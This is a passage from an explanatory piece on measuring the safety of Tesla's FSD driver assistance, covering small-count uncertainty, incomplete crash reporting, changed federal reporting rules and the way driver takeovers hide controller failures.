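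The same problem affects the nine visibility crashes. If FSD drove three billion miles over the period when they occurred, a figure assumed here for illustration, there was one such crash every 333 million miles. With only nine crashes, the uncertainty from chance alone runs from about one every 176 million miles to one every 730 million. If 1% of the miles were in glare, fog or dust, the rate in those conditions would be one every 3.3 million miles, a hundred times higher, so the choice of miles affects the estimate far more than the small number of crashes does.

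### Missing reports

A count is only as good as the reporting behind it. If the records capture a share *q* of the departures, three million miles with no recorded departure no longer support a limit of one per million. The limit becomes

$$r < \frac{3.0}{q\,m}$$

With one departure in ten recorded, the fleet needs 30 million miles. With *q* unknown, no distance is enough.

There is direct evidence that *q* is below one even for crashes. Tesla told investigators that limitations in its internal data and labelling prevented it from uniformly identifying crashes that occurred with FSD engaged, and NHTSA believes this could have led to under-reporting during parts of the period. Jalopnik also mentions a separate investigation into late crash reports from Tesla.

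The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates serious accidents and makes safety recommendations. Its March 2026 report on crashes involving Ford's driver assistance criticised the lack of federal requirements for recording data and found that manufacturers were not sufficiently aware of crashes that occurred while partial automation was in use (NTSB, 2026). A manufacturer may not know it has a crash to report if the car doesn't transmit a record and nobody contacts the company.

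Changes to the federal order also affect the count. AAMVA, the association of North American motor vehicle administrators, describes a modified rule for less serious crashes of automated cars, which don't require a report within five days. A company must now report such a crash only if property damage exceeds $1,000 and its car was either the only vehicle involved or the one that struck the other. If an automated car drifts over a lane line and a car in the next lane runs into its side, the automated car caused the crash but was the one struck, so a minor crash of this kind can be missing from the data. A fall in reported crashes after the change would not show that the cars had improved.

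*Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (Hill and Parkinson, 2026) identifies three further fatal crashes in federal filings in November 2026, with Autopilot or FSD reported as engaged. That doesn't establish that either system caused the crashes, let alone that a camera failed, and redactions in the records leave the public little to check.

### Driver takeovers

Drivers prevent many lane departures, so crash records make the controller look more reliable than it is. Suppose faults would have taken cars out of their lanes 1,000 times, drivers corrected 990 of these, and one of the remaining ten led to a reported crash. The crash record then includes only one of the controller's 1,000 failures. If drivers come to trust the system more and miss 2% of failures instead of 1%, departures double from 10 to 20, even though the cameras and the network haven't changed.

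Counting takeovers as failures can overstate the number of failures. A nervous driver may grab the wheel when the car would have recovered on its own, and any driver may take over to let an ambulance pass. Drivers also choose when to use the system. If most switch it off as soon as fog appears, the fleet will have few fog-related takeovers per mile because it has driven few foggy miles with the system on.

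To partly account for late takeovers, NHTSA counts a crash in the FSD case if the system was engaged at any time in the 15 seconds before impact. A crash still counts if the driver takes the wheel one second before hitting a barrier, but the count leaves out cases where the driver takes over in time to avoid a crash.

Cars without a human driver remove this bias, although software may still correct or stop the car. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Safety Considerations for Automated Passenger Vehicles* (2026), such vehicles are generally limited to specific services in selected cities. Their departure rates would apply only to those cities and the sensors on those cars, which often include lidar and radar. They can't be used to estimate the rate for a private car that steers by cameras alone.

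For supervised cars, a developer could replay each takeover in simulation without the driver's correction and count how often the car would have left its lane. The simulation would have to reproduce the original sensor fault, such as the exposure of a dazzled camera or the drift in a GPS position. The developer would also need to check a sample of driving without takeovers to find lane departures that no driver noticed.
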